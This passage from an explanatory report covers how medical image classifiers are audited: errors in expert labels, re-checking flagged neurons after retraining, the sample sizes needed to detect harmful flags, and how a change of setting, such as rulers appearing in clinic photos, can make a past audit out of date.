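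Even expert labels may need checking first. Nie and colleagues rechecked one of the collections, which had been labelled by mathematicians with doctoral-level training, and found that five of the 42 proofs labelled correct were wrong. Dermatologists who label neurons as harmful or valid have less evidence to work from than a mathematician with a full proof, so their labels probably contain more errors.

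All of these tests were on mathematical proofs, which can be rejected for a single serious error. There is no such clear test for a flag. The closest equivalent would be to let software dismiss a flag only after confirming a specific reason, such as that the feature is on an expert's list of valid signs, or that adding it to images doesn't change the diagnosis. Nobody has measured how many harmful representations such a filter would wrongly dismiss.

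### Auditing again after a change

Each figure in these calculations applies to one version of a model. When the developer retrains the model, some of the earlier review remains useful. A dermatologist's verdict that rulers are irrelevant to melanoma still holds, because it is about medicine. But a verdict about neuron 154 may no longer apply after a full retraining, since the neuron may respond to something else. A lighter update can preserve more of the review. For example, Bykov and colleagues' text detector remained in place after fine-tuning.

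After an update, the developer should run the tool again and match the new flags to concepts that people have already judged. Reviewers need to examine the flags that match nothing, along with a sample of the rest to check that the old probabilities still hold. Suppose that software has been dismissing a kind of flag that was harmful less than 1% of the time. If the update has raised that share to 10%, a random sample of 29 such flags has a 95% chance of including a harmful one. If the share has risen only to 2%, the sample needs 149 flags for the same chance.

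A correction should get the same treatment as any other update, because it may leave the shortcut in place, as pruning did in the SemanticLens test.

The setting can also change while the model stays the same. When Dvijotham and colleagues took the diagnostic AI from their British test to an American screening centre that was new to it, its accuracy fell. They then retrained only the deferral program, CoDoC, on local cases. The AI and radiologists together again did better than either alone, even when CoDoC was retrained on just 40 cases. But about half of the mammograms now went to a radiologist, compared with 15% to 34% when CoDoC deferred to a single reader in Britain.

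A model audit can go out of date in the same way. Suppose reviewers allowed a classifier to keep its ruler neurons because the clinic's photographs never included rulers. If the clinic then started placing a ruler beside every mole, those neurons would begin to affect the diagnoses, even though nobody had changed the model.
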